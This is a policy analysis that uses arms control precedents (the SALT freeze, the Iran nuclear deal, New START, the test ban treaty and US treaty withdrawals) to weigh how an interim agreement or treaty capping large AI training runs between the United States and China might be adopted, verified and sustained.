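The United States and the Soviet Union extended the freeze without a new agreement. On 23 September 1977 the United States declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the freeze while talks continued, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet government made a matching statement two days later. The Carter administration treated its statement as a declaration of policy, so it did not need another vote in Congress. The freeze was now a political commitment rather than a legally binding one. It lasted until the two countries signed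 SALT II in 1979 and began observing that treaty informally instead.

In 1972 the US delegation pressed for a fuller agreement by warning that failure to reach one within five years could be grounds for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. A threat to leave a useful treaty is hard to believe, so AI negotiators probably couldn't rely on such a threat to force a second agreement.

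### What the freeze left out

Critics of the interim agreement object that it froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. By 1972 the United States could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says the United States was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology, and that the limits lost much of their value because the number of warheads kept growing. The United States eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles. That was 1,100 more warheads than single-warhead missiles in the same silos would have carried, and it required no new launchers.

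This growth was partly a concession to win support at home. According to a contemporary analysis reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept the agreements only if the United States modernised the forces it was allowed to keep. Senator Edmund Muskie had hoped for restraint instead. He argued in the Congressional Record that limiting missile defences should have let both countries suspend work on multiple warheads, since these were originally meant to overwhelm such defences.

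The agreement's definitions were also weak. It barred new silos for "heavy" missiles, but the delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States published its own definition, but the Soviet Union did not accept it and soon tested the SS-19, which was heavier than its existing light missiles and could carry several warheads. Members of Congress felt misled, but as Koplow explains, the United States had to concede that the missile did not violate the agreement.

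The objection is strong, but it does not show that the freeze was useless. The Soviet Union had been building silos quickly and had to stop, while the United States had no plans to build more. Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. Waiting for a way to count warheads would have left both launchers and warheads unlimited.

A freeze on the size of training runs would leave similar gaps, because developers could still improve their algorithms, run existing models on more chips, or train many smaller models. The freeze could still be useful for a year, but better algorithms would quickly weaken it if governments kept renewing it unchanged.

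### Would Washington and Beijing accept it?

In the United States, it is unclear whether the Constitution lets a president apply a treaty before the Senate consents. An agreement to apply a treaty provisionally is itself binding, so the president needs some authority to make one. If the agreement limits arms, the president must also comply with the 1961 arms control statute.

The Office of Legal Counsel defended Nixon's standstill partly by arguing that the treaty power includes temporary arrangements a president makes while negotiating. It pointed to the *modus vivendi*, a stopgap agreement that serves until a permanent one is ready. That argument would be hard to apply to an arrangement lasting several years, especially if the Senate had already refused its consent.

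Presidents have nonetheless applied treaties provisionally for long periods. The United States signed a maritime boundary treaty with Cuba in 1977, and the two governments kept it in operation for decades by exchanging notes, although the Senate never approved it. The United States also provisionally applied a 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining until 1998 without the Senate's consent. Neither treaty restricted a large domestic industry or American weapons, so both are weak precedents for an AI cap.

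Congress could supply the missing authority. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements That Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concludes that Congress can authorise a president to change the country's obligations under an existing arms control treaty without the Senate's separate consent. By the same reasoning, a statute could probably authorise an interim freeze, as the joint resolution did in 1972.

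China seems to accept provisional application in principle. It joined the Vienna Convention in 1997 and so, unlike the United States, is directly bound by Articles 18 and 25. It also signed the 1994 seabed agreement and applied it provisionally before ratifying it. The UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), a resolution on the Commission's guide, passed without a vote, so no government formally opposed it. But the resolution only "takes note" of the guide, and the seabed agreement did not limit Chinese weapons or technology. Whether China would apply a security treaty before ratifying it is therefore largely untested.

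### A one-year freeze followed by a treaty

Suppose the two presidents sign an interim agreement on 1 July 2027 that bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP for one year. They promise to observe it from signature, and Congress then approves it by joint resolution along with a temporary ban on such runs by American developers. Negotiators begin work on a full treaty the same day. The dates below assume that Congress and the two governments move as fast as they did in 1972, that the treaty talks take a year, as New START's did, and that the treaty then waits the median 338 days.

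| Date | Event | What restrains developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The presidents sign the interim agreement | In the United States, mostly voluntary cooperation |
| 5 November 2027 | Congress approves it and passes the ban | American law |
| 8 November 2027 | The interim agreement enters into force | The agreement and domestic law |
| 1 July 2028 | The presidents sign the treaty | The same |
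| 8 November 2028 | The interim agreement expires | Nothing, unless the governments extend it |
| 20 January 2029 | A new US president takes office | Nothing, unless the governments extend it |
| 4 June 2029 | The treaty enters into force | The treaty and any law that implements it |

The interim agreement would be in force four months before OpenAI's target date of March 2028, and the treaty would take effect fifteen months after that date. The joint resolution would also need fewer Republican votes than the treaty.

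But one year is too short, because the freeze would expire the day after the 2028 presidential election, 208 days before the treaty took effect. The two governments could close the gap by applying the treaty provisionally from 8 November, but the new president could end provisional application by giving notice in January, unless the text required longer notice. A safer design would let the interim agreement continue automatically while the treaty awaited ratification, up to a fixed limit of perhaps two years. Congress would need to give its ban the same end date.

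### If the treaty fails

If the Senate rejected the treaty while the interim agreement was still in force, the freeze would continue until its own expiry date, because it would rest on a separate text and a separate vote. The Article 18 duty might also continue for a while, since a Senate defeat does not by itself mean that the president has abandoned the treaty. After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, for example, the Clinton administration said it would still respect its obligations as a signatory.

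Once the freeze expired, the presidents could issue parallel statements like those of 1977, but these would do less for AI than they did for missiles. Carter could keep his promise by not ordering new silos, but a president could not hold private developers to a policy statement after the statutory ban had lapsed. China might be able to restrain its companies for longer, but it would have little reason to once American companies had resumed training.

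A year-long freeze would still delay new models, but by less than a year if developers added chips or improved their algorithms in the meantime. For example, a training run might need six months on the chips a developer has when the freeze begins. Without the freeze, it could finish in month six. If the developer doubled its chips during the freeze, the run could start in month 13 and take three months, a delay of nine months. If better algorithms also cut the necessary computation to a third, in line with the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the run would take one month and the delay would shrink to seven.

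Limiting new data centres during the freeze would preserve more of the delay. It would also reduce the advantage of a government that had spent the year preparing to restart, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. But a construction freeze would cost developers and their investors much more than a pause in the largest training runs, and it might be harder to get through Congress.

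## Whether political commitments last: the Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was a political commitment, like the statements that kept the missile freeze going in 1977. Those statements were only a few sentences long, but the Iran deal was far more detailed, with numerical limits and inspectors to check them. Iran kept to its main limits for about three and a half years. The United States left the deal during that time, after a new president took office.

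### What the deal required

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors in return for the others lifting their nuclear-related sanctions.

Most of the restrictions concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs about 90 percent. Centrifuges do the work by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The UN Security Council annexed the deal to its *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which gives these limits:

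| Part of the programme | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment plant | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow, a second enrichment site | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | Continuous surveillance | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | All Iranian production | 25 years |

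Sanctions relief did not start until the International Atomic Energy Agency verified Iran's first steps on 16 January 2016, 186 days after the deal. The INF Treaty took 176 days from signature to entry into force, so this political commitment was no quicker than the fastest ratified treaties. Iran and the six powers had also needed 20 months to get from an interim accord in November 2013 to the full deal.

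### Why Obama made it a political commitment

John Kerry said the deal was not a treaty because the Senate no longer passed treaties. Obama also did not need a new law, because the sanctions statutes already let him waive the sanctions, as Weybrecht (2015) explains in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*. The non-binding form avoided the objection that a binding deal without a vote in Congress would be unconstitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *State Department indicates that the Iran deal is not legally binding*.

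Congressman Mike Pompeo asked the State Department why the text of the deal had no signatures. The department replied in November 2015 that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and consisted of political commitments. It said the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's understanding that the United States could reimpose sanctions. These safeguards protected the United States against Iranian cheating but did not protect Iran if a later president abandoned the deal.

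An article in the Atlantic had compared the deal to agreements that Congress authorises, such as NAFTA, and argued that the next president could not simply repudiate it. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) pointed out that the State Department's letter undercut this argument. Weybrecht adds that any discretion the law gave Obama to waive sanctions also allowed his successor to restore them.

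Resolution 2231 complicated the question of whether the deal was binding, because UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions. The resolution "endorses" the deal and "urges" full implementation, which is the language of recommendation. But it "decides" that the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran will end, that they will return if a set procedure is completed, and that the resolution itself will expire after ten years. The resolution did not order the United States to lift its own sanctions. European diplomats nonetheless maintained that it made the whole deal binding. The Obama and Trump administrations both disagreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*.

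### The senators' letter and the review act

On 9 March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. Senator Tom Cotton's office published the text as *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. The senators said they would regard any deal that Congress had not approved as an agreement between Obama and Ayatollah Khamenei, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer.

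Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking a deal would be "a blatant violation of international law" (Rome, 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*). On the American reading of the deal's status, the senators were right. They had therefore clearly warned Iran of the risk four months before it accepted the deal. The final text records that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

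In May 2015 Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which applied to any nuclear agreement with Iran "regardless of the form it takes". The president had to send Congress the text within five days of reaching an agreement. Congress then had 30 days to review it, or 60 if the text arrived in the summer. During the review the president could not lift statutory sanctions, and a joint resolution of disapproval would have stopped him from lifting them afterwards.

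But Obama could veto such a resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The act therefore let 34 senators save the deal, the same number that could have defeated it as a treaty.

On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed, so the resolution never reached the president for a veto. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 to reject a bill approving the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015). The deal went ahead anyway, because the act did not require Congress to approve it.

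### Compliance and the American exit

Inspectors' reports from January 2016 to February 2018 all documented Iran's compliance with the nuclear limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes. In March 2018 a senior State Department official, Brian Hook, said Iran was complying.

Donald Trump objected mostly to the deal's terms. The limits would expire, and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The review act required the president to certify every 90 days that, among other things, sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. In October 2017 Trump declined to certify this, which gave Congress a fast procedure for restoring the sanctions, but Congress did not use it.

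On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would stop implementing the deal and reimpose all the sanctions it had lifted. The text had no withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give notice, and he did not use the deal's procedure for disputes.

Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of the economic benefits. Inspectors verified the first breaches in July 2019, when Iran exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and reached 20 percent in January 2021. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring the deal required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, and in April it began enriching to 60 percent.

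Joe Biden tried to revive the deal. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which he could not give. Britain, France and Germany blame Iran for the failure, saying in the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) that Iran rejected two offers in 2022.

### Snapback and war

The deal's designers expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then veto new UN sanctions, so they included a procedure called snapback. Any country in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no such resolution passed within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia or China could not prevent this with a veto, because vetoing the resolution would also end the relief.

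The Trump administration tried to use snapback in 2020. Most Council members replied that the United States had lost the right to use it when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, when Iran had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the resolution endorsing the deal was due to expire.

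China, Russia and Iran refused to accept the result. Their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) argues that the Europeans had themselves stopped honouring the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans say they began that procedure in January 2020. Snapback worked inside the Council as its designers intended, but China and Russia, both permanent members, say they have no duty to apply the sanctions.

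By then Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, on 13 June 2025, and the United States had followed with its own strikes later that month. Just before the attacks, Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not account for the stockpile, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

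A larger war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in February 2026. An interim agreement in mid-June was supposed to lead to nuclear talks but soon collapsed, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). By early November Iranian officials were reportedly reviewing new nuclear proposals. Iran still insists that its enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

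The legal form of the 2015 deal does not explain these wars. Iran chose to enrich far beyond any civilian need, Israel and the United States chose to attack, and the three governments had many other quarrels. The American exit removed Iran's main reason to keep the limits, but leaving a treaty would have done the same.

### Would a treaty have done better?

Making the deal a treaty, as its critics often say Obama should have done, would have helped only if the extra time had not caused the deal to fall through, the Senate had approved it, and treaty status had then kept Trump from leaving.

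The Senate would almost certainly have rejected the deal as it stood. The 42 senators who prevented a vote on disapproval were 25 short of the 67 needed for a treaty. Even with the four Democrats who had sided with the opponents and the seven Republicans who had not signed the open letter, a treaty would have needed another 14 votes from senators who had signed. The House vote suggests that an agreement submitted to both houses would have failed too. A tougher deal might have won more votes, but Iran would have had to accept it.

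Even a treaty might not have prevented the US exit, since presidents have left Senate-approved treaties without asking Congress. But a treaty would probably have required some months' notice, giving the other governments more time to negotiate. Repealing the US sanctions laws would have made an exit harder, though presidents can impose many sanctions by executive order. The deal required the administration to seek repeal by October 2023 at the latest, more than five years after Trump withdrew from it.

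Some evidence suggests that a required vote in Congress would have mattered. When Trump refused to certify the deal in October 2017, Republicans controlled both houses, and simple majorities could have restored the sanctions. Most of them had opposed the deal in 2015, yet they let it stand. They may have been unwilling to take responsibility for ending it. But they knew that Trump could end it himself, so their inaction doesn't show how they would have voted if the decision had been theirs alone.

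Delay would have been dangerous mainly because of the 2016 US presidential election. The interim accord of 2013, which the governments had extended twice, already restrained Iran's nuclear programme, so Iran would not have been free to expand it at once. If a treaty signed on 14 July 2015 had taken as long as New START to enter into force, it would have done so on 12 May 2016. If it had taken about 490 days, the median for bilateral and multilateral arms treaties together, it would have entered into force on 15 November 2016, a week after Trump won. After another ten weeks' delay, Trump would have been in office and could have declined to ratify it.

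In 2015, the realistic alternative to the nuclear deal was probably a longer interim accord or no deal. Even a treaty with the same terms would not have restrained Iran indefinitely. The limit on centrifuges at Natanz would have expired in January 2026 even if everyone had complied.

### What carries over to a training cap

If the American and Chinese presidents announced a cap on 1 July 2027 and it took as long to start as the Iran deal did, it would begin on 3 January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A treaty that took 338 days to start, the median for bilateral nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow that took effect, would begin five months later. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal 473 days after taking office. A president who took office in January 2029 and withdrew from the cap equally quickly would do so in May 2030.

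The cap would then have lasted 28 months. That would be a poor result for a weapons treaty, but those months would cover the period when developers hope to automate their own research. The value of that time would depend on whether governments used it to improve safety methods and inspections, because developers would resume with better algorithms and probably more chips. This comparison assumes a finished text in July 2027, but a short statement by two presidents would settle far less than the Iran deal did.

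An AI cap between only the United States and China might collapse faster than the Iran deal did. Iran kept to its limits for a year after the United States left, partly because five other powers were still in the deal and some of them were offering trade. If the United States left the AI cap, China would have no remaining partner and little reason to wait before exceeding it.

The Iran deal was easier to accept because each side could undo many of its own steps. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and did not have to destroy them, while the United States waived sanctions laws without repealing them. But this also meant Iran could rebuild once the deal failed.

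A mutual pause in large training runs would also be easy to reverse, since developers would keep their chips and staff and could start again. Other concessions are much harder to take back. If Washington loosened its export controls in return for a cap, it could later block new chip sales to China, but it could not recover the chips already delivered. A snapback clause could not recover them either. When the form of an agreement gives so little protection against a change of president, it is safer for each side to pause in return for the other's pause.

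Congress could adapt the review act to AI, because its definition covers promises that have no legal force. But the act worked by freezing sanctions relief that Obama needed to deliver. A similar law would give Congress leverage over a president who offered China looser chip controls. If the president offered only to restrain American developers, Congress would have no such relief to freeze and would have to use its control over spending and over any new penalties for developers.

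## Whether ratified treaties last: New START, the test ban and withdrawal clauses

Ratification did not keep New START fully in operation, though critics of the Iran deal often assume that a ratified treaty would have lasted. New START set numerical limits and provided for inspections to check them. Inspections ended after nine years, and Russia suspended its participation three years later. Yet both governments said they kept to the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

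### Russia suspends New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to VOA. Inspections mattered most for the warhead limit, because satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, using a clause meant for temporary exemptions. It said sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States, which American officials denied. Russia then called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was breaking the treaty. Without inspections, the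 department could not adequately verify the warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

On 21 February 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and of meddling with nuclear facilities, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Two weeks earlier, the Russian Foreign Ministry had said it would make no concessions on the treaty until Washington changed its "hostile policy", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The main quarrel was therefore about Ukraine rather than nuclear weapons. A dispute over Taiwan could damage a ratified AI treaty in the same way.

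Russia stopped sending the data and notifications that New START required. It promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and to keep warning the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

In its fact sheet *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and said that Russia was still bound by the treaty. New START had no suspension clause. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice, and international law lets a government suspend a two-party treaty if the other side seriously breaches it. But the United States did not accept that the war in Ukraine excused Russia from its obligations.

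The United States responded with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a government takes to make another comply again. From June 2023 it withheld its own data and notifications and suspended Russian inspectors' visas, UPI (2023) reported. It said it could reverse these steps and was still observing the central limits, according to APA's *US* (2023).

| Period | Legal position | Inspections | Central limits |
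|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | In force | Yes | In effect from 2018, after a seven-year phase-in |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | In force | None | Both sides said they complied |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | In force, though Russia claimed to have suspended it | None | Both sides said they complied |
| After 5 February 2026 | Expired | None | No sign of a breach by late September 2026 |

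New START's limits remained in force after inspections stopped. The United States and Russia could tolerate this because each could still watch the other's silos, submarines and bomber bases from space. If China expelled inspectors from its data centres but promised to observe a training cap, the United States would have much less evidence of whether China was keeping its promise.

### What happened when the treaty expired

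New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used that extension in early 2021, days before the treaty would have lapsed. The Senate did not have to vote again because the option was in the text it had approved in 2010. The treaty did not allow another extension in 2026.

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for another year without a treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators for New START, called this a "handshake between the two presidents", according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Donald Trump at first called it a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia had received no formal answer by 4 February, the day before the treaty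 expired.

Trump called New START "badly negotiated" hours after it expired and said that experts should work on a new treaty (DW (2026)). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did.

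The United States also wanted a new treaty to cover China, which refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage". By late September no talks on a replacement had begun. American officials denied having an informal deal, but neither side appeared to have deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. This is less certain for warheads than for launchers, since either country could have added warheads to existing missiles without the other seeing it.

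Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the Chinese and Russian account in Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. An analyst quoted in Cole (2026), *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, thought China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations.

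A president can easily end a treaty that has an expiry date by letting the date pass. To end New START, Trump did not need to give notice, claim that Russia had cheated or ask Congress. A president who wants to leave a treaty with no expiry date has to withdraw from it and take the blame.

Mutual restraint after expiry may also be fragile. Gottemoeller warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia might add them faster. Both countries keep spare warheads in storage, but moving them onto missiles takes time and involves many people at known bases. An AI developer, by contrast, could start a large training run in a data centre already running other work.

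### Russia revokes its test ban ratification

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected it. In October 2023 Putin said Russia could withdraw its ratification as a "tit-for-tat response" to the United States. The lower house of parliament voted 415 to 0 to withdraw the ratification, and the upper house voted 156 to 0, according to Kuramitsu (2023) in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Putin signed the law on 2 November. Lavrov wrote to the United Nations the same day, and the withdrawal took effect on 3 November, according to the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023).

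Russia could revoke its ratification of the test ban treaty quickly, with only a new law and a short letter, because the treaty had never entered into force. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events justified leaving.

Russia remained a signatory, "with all rights and obligations it entails", according to its Foreign Ministry (Interfax's *Russia notifies UN of CTBT ratification withdrawal*). It promised to continue its moratorium on testing unless the United States tested first, and to keep running the 30 monitoring stations on its territory. Some lawyers might argue that Russia no longer had even a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, because it had shown that it no longer meant to ratify, but the Arms Control Association's *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* calls that reading less likely.

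Russia's appeal to symmetry was partly an excuse, since Russia had lived with the imbalance for 23 years and acted only when relations collapsed over Ukraine. But the imbalance gave Putin a simple justification. A two-party AI treaty could avoid this problem if the governments exchanged ratification documents on the same day. If China instead ratified early to encourage the Senate, and the Senate refused, Beijing could cite Russia's example and withdraw its ratification.

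### American exits from ratified treaties

The United States has left three major security treaties since 2002.

| Treaty | Senate vote | President who signed | President who left | Exit took effect | Years in force for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | 88–2 | Nixon | George W. Bush | 13 June 2002 | 29.7 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 93–5 | Reagan | Trump | 2 August 2019 | 31.2 |
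| Open Skies | No recorded count | George H. W. Bush | Trump | 22 November 2020 | 18.9 |

Bush said the ABM Treaty kept the United States from building defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Trump accused Russia of deploying a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and his officials complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. Trump left Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, after accusing Russia of restricting the flights.

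Republican presidents signed all three treaties and later withdrew from them. The two recorded Senate votes were nearly unanimous. This weakens the argument that a president will hesitate to abandon a treaty his own party supported, at least after two or three decades, when most of the senators who voted for it have left the Senate.

All three treaties lasted far longer than the few years an AI cap would need to cover. But these presidents withdrew from them after the weapons or the set of rivals had changed, and similar changes in AI might take two or three years.

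In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from a treaty that the Senate had approved, the 1992 UN climate convention, which is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith has argued that a later president can rejoin a treaty using the Senate's original consent. If she is right, a president could rejoin a Senate-approved treaty capping AI without a new Senate vote, though developers might have trained larger models in between.

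### Why a president can leave alone

The Constitution provides a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. Presidents usually ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate in the nineteenth century, but increasingly acted alone in the twentieth.

The main test of whether a president can end a treaty alone came after December 1978, when Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing and gave Taiwan a year's notice that he was ending its defence treaty with the United States. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

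In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss *Goldwater v. Carter* without hearing argument, but the justices disagreed on why. Four thought that treaty termination was a political question, unsuitable for courts. Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress had not voted to oppose Carter. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because the power to recognise foreign governments belongs to the president. The Court therefore never held that a president may end any treaty he likes, though in practice nobody has been able to stop a president from ending one.

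Under Powell's opinion, Congress might get a court to hear such a case if it were in open conflict with the president, as it would be if a president defied the 2023 law on leaving NATO.

Congress had earlier tried a weaker restraint. In December 2019 it required the administration to give it 120 days' notice before notifying other countries of a withdrawal from Open Skies. The administration announced its withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A president who wanted to leave an AI cap would probably make the same claim, and developers might finish a training run before a court decided the case.

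### What survival data can show

Individual exits are weak evidence of how long treaties usually last. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compares treaties and executive agreements using the State Department's annual list, *Treaties in Force*. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. He used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. This method can include agreements that were still in force when the study ended, whose full lifespan is still unknown.

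Treaties still lasted longer than executive agreements after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether different parties held the White House and Congress. He attributes the difference to how politically difficult it is to win the Senate's consent, and infers that foreign governments can trust treaties more.

Even if treaties are much more likely than executive agreements to last for decades, they may be only slightly more likely to last for the life of an AI cap. Suppose, for illustration, that an executive agreement has a 4 percent chance of ending each year and a treaty has a 2 percent chance.

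| Years after entry into force | Executive agreements surviving | Treaties surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 66% | 82% |
| 30 | 29% | 55% |

After 30 years, nearly twice as many treaties as executive agreements survive. The gap after three years is only six percentage points, and a government might reasonably give up that much durability to start the cap a year earlier.

The comparison is also uncertain because presidents choose between treaties and executive agreements partly by how long they expect to need the agreement. They often ask the Senate to approve extradition or tax agreements that both countries expect to need indefinitely, and use executive agreements for temporary programmes. Controlling for the subject removes some of this difference, but two defence agreements with the same country can still have very different purposes.

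Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko's most serious omission is how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The United States made four successive agreements with Taiwan to supply cotton and other farm products, the last in 1967. Nyarko's measure would count each replaced agreement as having ended, even though the cooperation continued. Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States, part of a random sample of 234 from around the world. Among the 76, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term.

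She thinks a fixed term can make a promise more believable. The coffee-exporting countries that negotiated a quota agreement in 1962 could not have agreed on permanent shares. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominance, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let them cooperate first and renegotiate later, and by 1983 Brazil's share of the quota had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

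A training cap would raise a similar dispute. China would have little reason to accept a permanent ceiling that might preserve an American lead, but it might accept the same ceiling for two years. Koremenos's theory favours a fixed term for AI because nobody can predict how algorithms, chips or the balance between the two countries will change. But her argument depends on the parties renewing the agreement, and the United States and Russia had nothing to replace New START when it expired.

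### How much notice an AI treaty should require

Most arms control treaties let a government leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The government makes that judgment itself, so the condition rarely prevents an exit. The notice period is usually the more important restriction, because it gives the other parties time to negotiate or to prepare for the withdrawal.

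*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for a treaty that caps training compute. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined, and that a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training as the outsider's site opened.

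A four-month notice period would be fairly short. It falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied, so roughly seven in ten required longer. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, which in Finke's scenario would leave the outsider free to train for eight months while the members were still bound.

The proposed twelve-month notice period would make it harder for a new president to end a cap on impulse, and would give China and the treaty's American supporters time to change his mind. The proposed four-month period would protect members against a country that never joined. The table shows when the United States could leave if a president gave notice on taking office on 20 January 2029.

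| Model for the clause | Notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 3 months | 20 April 2029 |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 20 May 2029 |
| ABM and INF treaties | 6 months | 20 July 2029 |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | 20 January 2030 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months | 20 January 2031 |

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave for about 14 years, and the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This could be the more relevant recommendation for a cap between only the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers.

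But a government can sometimes leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal if all parties agree, if the parties meant to permit it, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. In the last two cases the government must give at least 12 months' notice. It may also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, though the convention makes this hard to prove. Finke also recognises that a government with no lawful way out may be more likely to cheat.

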